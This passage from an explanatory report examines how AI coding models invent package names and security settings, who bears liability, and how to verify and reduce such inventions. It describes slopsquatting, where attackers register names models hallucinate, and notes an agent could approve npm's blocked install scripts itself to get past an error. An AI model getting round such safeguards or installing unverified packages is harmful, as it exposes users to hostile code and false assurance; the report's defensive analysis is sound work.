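The registrations are also a poor measure of attacks. Churilov found malware under one of the 25 names and did not inspect the contents of 22 others. Counting only the confirmed malware reduces the estimate to about 0.012 per 1,000 prompts, or one in 83,000. If the 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the estimate would be about 0.28 per 1,000. The actual rate could be anywhere in this 23-fold range, even before adjusting for repeated names.

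The 1.1% figure is for the end of the six months. About half of the registrations came in the second half of that period, so a developer who asked midway would have encountered fewer registered names. Registries also remove malware once they find it, as npm did in the confirmed case, but attackers could keep registering names after the study ended.

The estimate doesn't account for whether anyone installs the package. Many of the references were lines of code that load a package, which a developer still has to install. If a fifth of developers did so without investigating the package, the figure would fall from 0.3 to 0.06 per 1,000. A fifth is roughly the share who told Salerno and colleagues that they approve an agent's requests by default, but it is only an illustration here, because approving those requests is a different decision from trusting an unfamiliar package.

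Most packages have nothing to do with security, so not every installation would create false assurance, and the estimate mainly concerns exposure to hostile code. The rate for invented packages that claim to protect something must be lower, but Churilov did not count them separately.

### Why settings have no comparable figure

A similar estimate for silently ignored settings would require knowing how often models invent settings in files for programs that ignore unknown names. The largest counts come from Terraform, which rejects unknown names. The password-policy experiment was too small, and its models too old, to give a general rate. Combining the Terraform rate with the behaviour of the password software would describe a situation that nobody has observed.

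The second factor also has no single value. It is 0 for a strict program such as `sshd` and 1 for a program that ignores setting names it doesn't recognize. Calculating an average would require knowing how often people ask models to configure each kind of program, which no study has surveyed.

The formula shows why invented settings could cause false assurance far more often than invented packages, even if models invented both equally often. An invented package can't be installed until somebody registers its name, whereas a program that ignores unknown names accepts an invented setting immediately. If a model invented 27 settings per 1,000 requests, such a program would accept all 27, compared with 0.3 for packages. The 27 is borrowed from the package data for comparison, and the true rate for settings could be much higher or lower. We also don't know how many of those 27 users would test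 whether the protection worked, though developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues rarely doubted their own insecure programs, even when they knew somebody would inspect them.

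## Who bears the risk

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to block outside connections to the customer database. The agent writes an invented setting, the database software ignores it, and six months later a thief copies the addresses and order histories of 50,000 customers. The thief could also get in if the agent installed a slopsquatted package that stole the database password. The thief is most to blame in both cases, but the police may never find out who it was. Under present rules, the shop will probably pay for most of the damage, and the companies behind the agent and the model will pay little or nothing.

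### Who could prevent the loss, and who pays

| Party | Cheapest useful precaution | What it probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Try to connect from outside, or look up who published the package | Rarely anything, though the mistake may cost them their job |
| Employer (the shop) | Require those checks before a change goes live | Most of the loss, including any compensation to customers |
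| Customers | None | Whatever the shop does not compensate |
| Registry | Reserve names that models often invent | Usually nothing |
| Maker of the coding tool | Check names automatically before the agent uses them | At most the limit in its contract |
| Model provider | Train the model to invent less | At most the limit in its contract |

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the invented setting, that may be the maker of the database software, which is missing from the table. An error message for unknown setting names would protect all its users. Failing that, it is the developer, because a test connection takes a minute or two and requires access to the running system, which the developer has.

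The maker of the coding tool can probably guard against slopsquatted packages at the lowest cost. A rough estimate from Churilov's data is that one prompt in 3,300 produces an invented package name that somebody has since registered. The answers to those 3,300 prompts would contain about 2,300 package references. If developers spent five minutes investigating each reference, at a cost of $5 each, finding that one name would cost about $11,500. If the tool automatically looked up each package's age and publisher for a tenth of a cent, it would cost about $2.30. These prices are assumptions, and developers would not investigate packages they already know, but the difference is too large for either point to reverse it.

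### What providers promise in their contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business customers, make customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. Anthropic does not promise that outputs are accurate. It limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data. If the shop had spent $3,000 a month, it could recover at most $36,000, and much of the cost of a breach would be excluded.

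Individuals get less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit its liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120. Anthropic disclaims any warranty of security and tells users not to rely on outputs or actions without confirming them independently. It also warns that outputs may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity", a description that fits an invented security setting. The terms also cover Claude Code when someone uses it through an individual plan. A freelancer who builds a shop's website on such a plan agrees to cover Anthropic's costs, as far as the law allows, if the website leads to a claim against Anthropic.

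An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic's indemnity for business customers covers outputs only when a third party claims that the customer has infringed its intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, limit the indemnity for outputs in the same way. Neither indemnity covers the shop if its customers sue it over the leak.

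OpenAI's clause on code generation is a single sentence warning that other people's licences may apply to the code. Its clause on agents makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for supervising the agents in proportion to the possible consequences.

Technology companies sometimes accept security risk. In a contract filed with US regulators, the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to cover third-party claims against a customer over a security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it. But a cloud company controls the servers it promises to protect, whereas a model provider usually can't see how a customer has set up its systems. A small shop also has little power to negotiate such a clause.

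Other companies are also passing the risk to users. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their bank login would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly said that customers could apply for reduced bereavement fares within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

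Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

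The ruling has little authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions do not bind any court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Business Law Today noted that it is not a court decision but described it as a useful reminder that companies answer for their AI tools. Air Canada's defence was also weak. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers never had to decide whether such terms could have protected it.

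The reasoning fits a company whose chatbot misinforms its own customers, as Cursor's support bot did about its login policy. The shop's customers could make a similar argument if its chatbot had told them their data was encrypted when it was not. The reasoning would help the shop less in a claim against the maker of its coding agent. A professional developer has agreed to terms that require checking the output, which makes it harder to argue that relying on it was reasonable, and a large provider would surely cite those terms in court.

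A later US ruling gave warnings more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The case concerned defamation, and the journalist had not believed the claim, so the ruling does not settle what happens when a user relies on false security advice and suffers a loss.

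### The new EU rules on defective products

EU law will soon limit the liability that companies can exclude by contract, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and no contract term can reduce the victim's claim. The rules cover products that go on sale or into service after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text had December 9, which is still the date in the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new ones.

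Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. With less than four months left before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament by December 4. Victims in late countries may have to wait, because a person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone.

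The directive would not help anyone in the online shop example. Only individuals can claim, so the shop cannot. Its customers can claim only for death or injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A leak is none of these, and the directive also excludes privacy infringements and purely financial losses.

The customers' better claim is against the shop, under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation in this position has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The shop could not count a setting that does nothing as a security measure, so it would have to rely on whatever else it had in place.

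#### When an invented control causes physical damage

An invented setting could lead to a successful claim if it were in a physical product. Suppose a manufacturer sells an electric heater whose software contains an invented setting meant to block remote commands. An intruder switches the heater on and starts a fire in someone's kitchen. The manufacturer has to pay for the kitchen, because a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and the intruder's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer could try to recover the money from the maker of the coding agent that wrote the setting. But the agent is not a component of the heater, so that claim would probably depend on their contract and its limit on liability.

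Liability for a slopsquatted package is clearest when the package destroys personal data. Suppose a hobbyist's coding agent installs one that wipes a folder of family photos. The hobbyist could claim the recovery costs from the company that sold the agent, but would first have to prove that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect once the hobbyist shows that one is likely. A warning to check every package would not in itself make a defective agent safe, although a court could reduce the award if the hobbyist had been careless. The hobbyist could not claim for files also used for work.

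The person who uploaded the package is unlikely to appear in court. The registry has some protection, because hosting free and open-source software does not count as supplying a product unless it is part of a commercial activity. That exception fits PyPI, which is run by a non-profit foundation, better than npm, which belongs to Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

#### Whether a model's answer is a product

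The directive does not treat information or "the mere source code of software" as a product. If a chatbot recommends a setting that does not exist, its answer may therefore count as information, and its maker would not be liable for it under these rules. An agent that edits the file or runs the install command does more than inform the user, so a claim against its maker looks stronger. In ActuIA's view, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for the kinds of damage the directive covers even if it is not at fault. It is uncertain how courts will treat advice alone, because the rules do not apply yet.

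### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Regulators will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies directly in EU countries, but they still have to organise its enforcement. The Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026) reports that a German parliamentary committee approved a bill for this in October.

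The Act requires products to have a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access. The heater with the invented setting would fail both requirements, whether a person or an AI wrote the line.

For packages, the relevant duty is due diligence. A manufacturer that builds third-party components into a product, including free ones, has to make sure they do not compromise the product's security. The Act's introductory text suggests checks such as reviewing a component's history of security updates and searching public databases of known vulnerabilities. Reviewing the history could expose a slopsquatted package, because a newly registered package has hardly any updates. A database search would probably miss the package until somebody had reported the malware.

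The Act can help victims win a claim under the directive, though it does not give them compensation directly. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. The online shop is again mostly outside these rules, because it runs a website and does not sell software or devices.

### The US position

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive. Contract law and each state's law on negligence and defective products decide most cases. US courts usually enforce liability limits between businesses, and in many states a business cannot sue for negligence over a purely financial loss when a contract covers the matter. So the shop would probably get no more than its contract allowed.

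Product liability can also depend on whether a claim concerns a product or information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of the Character.AI app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Because this was an early ruling and the harm was a death, it is weak support for a company that lost money by relying on a hallucinated security setting.

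The shop could also get into trouble if it repeats the false assurance to its customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about how they protect data. A privacy policy stating that the database accepts no outside connections would be untrue, even if the shop believed it.

### How security organisations classify the problem

Many of these rules depend on what a company should have known, and two widely used catalogues make it hard to claim ignorance of the risk. One is the 2025 list of the ten main risks of applications built on language models, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP includes misinformation in the list, gives recommendations of nonexistent code libraries as an example, and identifies users' excessive trust as part of the problem.

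MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. One entry covers finding out what models invent, and another, "Publish Hallucinated Entities", covers creating something real under an invented name, such as a package or a website. Slopsquatting fits both ATLAS and OWASP's catalogue, but an ignored setting fits only OWASP's, because the protection is missing whether or not anyone attacks the system.

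Under the EU directive, manufacturers can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would be hard to use for package hallucination, because OWASP and MITRE have described it publicly. For the same reason, professional users such as security teams would struggle to explain why they had never heard of the risk.

### Should professional users or providers bear the loss?

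One argument for making professional users bear the risk is that they know more about their own systems. A developer can see which version of the database software is running, what a security setting is supposed to protect and how much damage a failure would do. The model provider usually knows none of this. Professionals have always been responsible for code they copy from a forum or receive from a junior colleague, and they would have less reason to check if somebody else paid for their mistakes. A provider also cannot insure a customer against a breach costing millions for $20 a month, so full liability would lead it to raise prices or refuse security questions, including the many it answers correctly.

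This argument assumes that professionals will check an agent's work if they bear the loss from its mistakes. They already bear that loss, and the survey by Wu and colleagues showed that many still don't check. Companies also sell agents as a way to finish work without supervising each step, and a developer who independently confirmed every action, as Anthropic's consumer terms require, would lose much of that benefit.

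The argument for putting more of the risk on providers is that a few companies make the leading models and coding tools, and they can find out which names their models tend to invent. One automatic check in a popular tool would protect more people than any amount of advice to developers. As long as customers bear nearly all the loss, a provider's only reason to pay for that check is its reputation, and most victims never learn that a model was involved. The EU directive eases the burden of proof on similar grounds, because manufacturers understand their products better than the people they injure do.

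Politicians are having the same argument. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and supply AI systems, and does not give the shop a right to compensation. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the practical difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and sell an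 AI system.

It seems fairest to divide losses from hallucinated controls according to which check would have prevented them. A tool maker should be responsible for errors that an automatic lookup would catch, such as installing a day-old package from an unknown publisher or writing a setting that is missing from a published list of valid names. A professional user should be responsible for whether the protection works on their own system, because only they can test it. Consumers should bear neither loss because they have no realistic way to check. Current contracts place nearly all of the loss on the user in every case. Changing them would still not help a developer who runs a free model on a laptop, since there may be no provider able to pay.

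## How to check that a control exists and works

When a model suggests a control, the user can check it by asking four questions. A control can pass one of these checks and still fail another.

| Question | Check for a package | Check for a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name exist? | Look it up in the registry | Validate the file against the program's list of settings |
| Is it the thing intended? | Compare it with the project's own install instructions, and check its publisher and age | Read the manual for the installed version |
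| Is it in force? | Confirm that the program calls it | Read back the effective configuration |
| Does it stop what it should? | Give it input that it should reject | Attempt what the setting should block |

The last two checks apply only to packages meant to protect something. For other packages, the main danger is hostile code, so the second question matters most.

### Why a registry lookup is not enough

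A program can check whether a package exists by requesting its page from PyPI or npm. The registry returns status code 200 if the package exists and 404 if it does not. Any other response, such as an error from an overloaded server, does not show whether the package exists, and Churilov recorded names with such responses as unknown.

An unregistered package cannot be installed, so a 404 mainly helps developers remove a false name from their code before somebody registers it. The danger comes from names that return 200, because those packages can be installed.

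Such a name can belong to the wrong package, as `pywfm` did. Software developer Tim Schipper's blog post *Slopsquatting* (2026) gives another harmless example. A model asked for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files may recommend `pip install tabula`, but that package formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`.

Schipper also looked up the 34 package names that his coding agents had tried to install in August 2026. Only one returned 404, and it was a real package that he had written but never published. An early version of his script had mistaken three ordinary words in the agents' prose, including "both" and "installation", for package names, and all three were registered on PyPI or npm. This data comes from one developer's laptop, but it shows that a lookup can miss a real package or find a match for a word that was never meant as a package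 name.

### Two detectors that look beyond the name

*Names Can Hurt* describes a two-layer detector. The first layer looks up the package in the registry. If the package exists, the second layer, a classifier made of 400 decision trees, uses ten features to predict whether it looks suspicious. Eight come from the name, such as its length, its use of words like "super" or "magic", and its similarity to one of 15,000 popular packages. The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub.

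A table of 24 common module names keeps the detector from flagging correct code such as `import cv2`. The detector checks this table only after a lookup returns a 404. If it checked the table first, an attacker could register a package called `cv2` and benefit from the real one's reputation.

The researchers tested the detector on 300 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered each one and tried again if the detector flagged a package. On 28.7% of prompts, the second answer also contained a flagged package. The rate was 0% to 10% on routine coding prompts and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to draw out false names. A larger Llama model then retried the failed prompts, which raised the share of prompts with an unflagged answer to 76%. The paper calls these answers free of hallucinations, but the detector may have missed some.

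The paper counts half of the flagged names, 90 of 179, as "low quality lookalikes" already registered on PyPI, which is probably too many. Of those 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, and `PIL` is the correct module name in code that uses Pillow, an image-processing package. Another 18 were for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also correct module names for packages with slightly different names. The table of module names could not correct these flags, because all six names exist on PyPI. The code was right if the model used these names to load a module, but using them in install commands would have given the developer the wrong package. The paper does not separate the two cases. Without these 54 flags, 36 of the remaining 125 (29%) were for registered names, which is still too many to rely only on looking up whether a name exists.

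The classifier's average F1 score was 0.98 out of 1, but each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 hallucinated names. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinated names that the classifier catches. A simple rule scored 0.99 on the same tests by flagging any package with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link. An attacker can add a link in a minute, and the researchers did not test whether this would fool the classifier. They also acknowledge that the classifier tends to flag new, legitimate packages.

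Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each flag a probability, so that an organisation can decide what to block and what to review. Each rule in their detector starts with two numbers, a and b, which act like a record of a earlier flags that were right and b that were wrong. As people review new flags, the probability becomes:

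(a + flags confirmed) / (a + b + flags reviewed)

For a name missing from PyPI, a is 98 and b is 2, so the detector's starting probability is 98%. For a recently registered package with no named author, a is 3 and b is 7, so it is 30%. If reviewers then found 20 such flags in a row to be false alarms, the probability would fall to 3/30, or 10%. The paper gives 13%, which does not follow from its formula. The researchers say the 30% is their own estimate.

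They tested the detector on 1,734 answers from six models. None of the 1,134 answers to realistic programming tasks loaded a nonexistent package. Of the other 600 answers, which were to prompts about obscure or invented libraries, 244 (41%) loaded one. Those prompts often named the library.

| | *Names Can Hurt* | Hillah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts | 0% to 10% still flagged after a retry | No false packages in 1,134 answers |
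| Prompts likely to produce false names | 40% to 73% still flagged after a retry | False packages in 41% of 600 answers |
| Reported accuracy | Average F1 of 0.98 | 91.5% of flags correct, 88.1% of false names caught |
| Main weakness | Very few hallucinated names in each test | A registry lookup supplied the correct answers |

In the study by Hillah and colleagues, checking age and authorship added ten flags, all for two real packages. The researchers count these flags as errors because the packages exist, and they do not accuse either package of being malicious. So neither study establishes that such details reveal a hostile package, but they are a reason for a person to look more closely.

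Someone checking a package should start from the project's official website or code repository and find the package name in the install instructions. Starting from the package's own page is less safe, because whoever published the package also chose its description and links.

### Safeguards for installing packages

Developers can also limit the damage from a package that passes these checks. Most available safeguards were designed for a different attack, in which someone takes over a popular package and publishes a malicious version.

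| Safeguard | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-package list: developers can install only packages that somebody has reviewed | A hostile package that the reviewer approves by mistake | Reasoning |
| Lockfile: a record of the exact version of every package a project uses | A package that was hostile when the project first installed it | Reasoning |
| Waiting period: the package manager refuses releases younger than, say, seven days | A hostile package that is older than the waiting period | Good evidence for hijacked packages, little for invented names |
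| Blocked install scripts: packages cannot run their own code during installation | Code that runs when a program loads the package | Evidence about how malware behaves |
| Isolated environment: installation happens in a container or virtual machine without real passwords | Harm inside that environment, or later if the package goes into a live system | Reasoning |

An approved-package list works best against invented package names, because a name a model has just made up will not be on it. It also stops an agent from adding a package without a person's knowledge. Google Cloud describes a reported case in which North Korean attackers uploaded hostile packages and a coding agent then helped add one to a cryptocurrency trading project. A registry lookup would not have stopped this, because the package existed.

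The evidence for waiting periods comes mainly from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish hostile versions of existing packages. Half of the 41 hostile releases were online for about three hours or less. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

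Popular packages have many users who may notice an attack quickly. A package under an invented name has almost none, so its publisher can wait. Churilov's data suggest that a short wait before installing would help little. The most recent of the 25 registrations he found was made 153 days after the end of April. When he checked the registries on day 191, even that package was 38 days old, so a seven-day wait would not have blocked any of them.

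A waiting period can also have exceptions. By default, version 11 of pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, waits until a release is one day old before installing it, but it accepts a younger release if no older one fits the request. A newly registered package has no older release, so pnpm would install it immediately. Recent versions of pnpm enforce the waiting period strictly if users set it themselves.

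Packages in a lockfile can also bypass a waiting period. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these features, Ruby's package manager Bundler exempts versions already in the lockfile. If an agent adds a hostile package on a laptop with no waiting period, the build server may install it from the lockfile without delay.

The evidence for blocking install scripts is stronger. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it examined attacked during installation. npm now blocks install scripts by default, a change GitHub announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). According to Stéphane Robert's blog, npm 12 came out on July 8. The block also covers a less obvious method that Socket had seen attackers use, where a small build file makes npm run code even though the package declares no install script.

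This change does nothing for Python users, but they can tell pip to accept only prebuilt packages, which do not run their own code during installation. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* points out that blocking install scripts also does not stop code that runs later. The hostile packages that flooded npm in August 2026, a month after npm 12 appeared, ran their code when a program loaded them. Blocking install scripts is also little help with `npx`, the command in the `react-codeshift` case, because `npx` is meant to run the package.

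### Validating a setting and reading it back

Waiting periods are themselves settings, and a model could easily get their names wrong. *Package managers need to cool down* counts at least fourteen names for them across different tools, including `minimumReleaseAge`, `min-release-age` and `exclude-newer`. People get them wrong too. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a project that had written `default: 4` in the settings for Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. The real name is `default-days`. Dependabot did not recognise the line and delayed nothing, although anyone reading the file would have seen a four-day wait. (Dependabot now waits three days by default, so the same mistake would do less harm.)

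Schema validation can catch this kind of error. A schema is a machine-readable list of the setting names a program accepts and the type of value each takes. Some programs have this check built in, through commands such as `sshd -t`, `nginx -t` and `terraform validate`.

A validator catches invented names only if its schema rejects names it does not list. JSON Schema, a widely used format, allows extra names unless the schema forbids them, so a file with an invented setting can pass. The schema must also match the installed version of the program. Like a strict parser, a validator cannot check whether a valid setting does what the user wanted.

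Reading back the effective configuration shows whether a valid setting is in force. Suppose a model correctly tells an administrator to add `PasswordAuthentication no` to the OpenSSH server's main configuration file, so that people can log in only with a cryptographic key. OpenSSH uses the first value it finds for each option, and many Linux systems load a folder of extra files before the rest of the main file. If one of those files contains `PasswordAuthentication yes`, the new line has no effect.

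The command `sshd -T` prints the values that result from combining all the files. In this case it would print `passwordauthentication yes`, and the administrator would know to look for the other file.

`sshd -T` reads the configuration files as they are now, so if nobody has restarted or reloaded the server since the last edit, the server may still be using older values. Some sections of the configuration also apply only to certain users or addresses, and the administrator has to specify a user and address with the `-C` option to see their effect.

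Settings are harder to check reliably in other programs. As the earlier PostgreSQL example showed, a database can store an invented setting and return its value when queried. The password-quality module has no command that prints its effective settings, so an administrator has to test it by trying passwords.

### Testing what a setting should block

A setting can exist and be in force and still not block all the access it is meant to prevent. Even if `sshd -T` prints `passwordauthentication no`, the server may accept passwords through `KbdInteractiveAuthentication`, which allows PAM to prompt for one. The administrator can check this by trying to log in with a password from a computer that does not offer a key.

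A generated password policy needs the same kind of test. Suppose a user asked for four rules, and the model wrote the lines discussed earlier: `check_userpass = 1`, `min_length = 14`, `max_repeated_chars = 3` and `remember = 12`. The tester should list the rules from the user's request, because a list taken from the file would leave out any rule the model omitted.

The tester then creates a temporary account, here called `marta`, and sets a password that obeys every rule. If the system rejects that password, something else is wrong, and later rejections won't show that the rules are enforced. Next, the tester tries passwords that each break one rule.

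| Rule the user asked for | Password to try | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No username in the password | `marta-Vq7#xLp2!` | Rejected |
| At least 14 characters | `Tq7#vLm2!xRz9` (13 characters) | Accepted |
| No more than three identical characters in a row | `Vq7#xaaaaLp2!Tz` | Accepted |
| No reuse of the last 12 passwords | The password from eleven changes ago | Accepted |

These results follow from the software's default settings, assuming it ignores the invented names. The tester would record three failures and replace the lines with `minlen = 14`, `maxrepeat = 3` and a `remember = 12` line for the password-history module. The tester would also need to switch that module on, then repeat all four tests in case a correction has broken something else.

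Each test password should only just break the rule it tests. The default minimum of eight characters would reject a seven-character password, and the tester might conclude that the 14-character rule was working. Trying the previous password could mislead the tester in the same way, because the history module, if it is running, blocks the last ten passwords by default.

The tester should also read the reason for each rejection and try the password again, because Vaidya and colleagues saw a second attempt succeed after the first failed. An administrator should not run the tests as root, the account with full rights, because by default the password-quality module warns root about a bad password but still accepts it.

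A rejection does not show which line caused it. The username test passes because `usercheck` is on by default, and the tester could confirm this by deleting `check_userpass` and trying again. Negative tests also cover only the routes that somebody tries. A web page for resetting passwords might not use PAM at all, so it needs its own test.

### Asking the model to confirm its answer

Asking the same model whether a setting or package exists is weak evidence, because the model answers from the same training that produced the name. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) found that models can detect their own hallucinations if they have learned enough about the subject. But a model is most likely to invent a name when it has not learned enough.

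In the best-known measurement for packages, Spracklen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek could recognise their own invented packages with an accuracy above 75%. Suppose a model names 1,000 packages, invents 40 of them and judges both real and invented names correctly 75% of the time. It would catch 30 inventions and miss 10, and it would also reject 240 real packages. A registry lookup would find every unregistered name with almost no effort. No one seems to have measured a comparable rate for invented settings.

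Research on other tasks gives more reason to be cautious about relying on a model to check its own work. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correct an error when a user shows it to them but miss the same error in their own output. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models told to repeatedly check and correct their answers changed more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

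A second model helps more if it is not closely related to the first. In *Names Can Hurt*, the larger Llama model failed on 71 of the 85 prompts that the smaller one failed, often giving the same false names. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come simply from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer.

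Self-checking still helps in some cases. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that when prompts contained fake package names, having small models review their own lists worked better than changing how they picked each token. But a model that reads the registry record or the official manual has evidence from outside its training, so its answer is more trustworthy.

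### What coding agents can check automatically

A coding tool can intercept every install command, compare the name with an approved list, look up the age and publisher of anything new, and ask a person about the rest. Schipper's agents issued 121 install commands in a month, for only 34 different names. At five minutes per name, reviewing them all would take less than three hours, and later months would take less time because most names would already be on the list.

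Large organisations can use automatic scanners to find hostile code. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested one for 37 days on 1,596 packages used by a multinational company, and it raised an average of 1.24 false alarms a day. In a second trial, on 91,949 packages from PyPI, it found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms. Free scanners also exist, but they detect only the signs of attack that somebody has written a rule for, as Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* says of its own scanner, GuardDog.

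Strict blocking is more disruptive. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional pnpm rule that rejects a release if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule blocked the installation of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Most of the failures among popular packages came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The rule also cannot detect a new package under an invented name, because there is no earlier release to compare it with.

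Safeguards like these should be outside the agent's control. npm lists the install scripts it has skipped so that a person can review them, but it also provides a command for approving them. An agent that can run any command could approve the scripts itself to get past an error.

After every edit to the settings, an agent can run a validator and compare the values it reads back with the ones it intended. This takes seconds and needs no extra equipment. Scripts can also run many negative tests. The password library includes `pwscore`, which checks a password without changing it. However, `pwscore` cannot test password reuse or show whether PAM is using the password-quality module, so a full test still needs a temporary account. To test databases and networks, the agent needs a copy of the system where a failed protection will do no harm. Building that copy may take more work than all the other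 checks combined.

Deciding what the system should refuse is the hardest part to automate. A person should write or approve the list of things to refuse before the agent starts work. Otherwise, an agent that has misunderstood the request would test against its own misunderstanding, and every test would pass.

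## Reducing invention in the model

The checks above all run after a model has written a name. If the model never invents the name, no false line enters the file, and an attacker who has registered the name gains nothing from it. Some remedies add information to the prompt, some change the model, and others restrict what it can write. Most measurements of these remedies concern packages.

### Retrieval, self-refinement and fine-tuning

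Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies on two small open models: DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which had invented relatively few packages in their main experiment, and CodeLlama 7B, which had invented many.

For retrieval, the researchers took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and had a language model write questions that each one could help answer, which produced 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For each request, a program added the five closest statements to the prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid. If it rejected one, they had it answer again without that package, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they removed the invented packages from the answers they had collected and trained the models further on the remaining 560,000 samples.

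| Remedy | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder | Invented packages, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama because that model tends to call almost any package valid.

Fine-tuning reduced inventions the most but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues later tested the same fine-tuned models and found a much larger loss for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. They also found that the models often ignored formatting instructions. The training examples ended in lists of packages, not programs, which may explain both problems.

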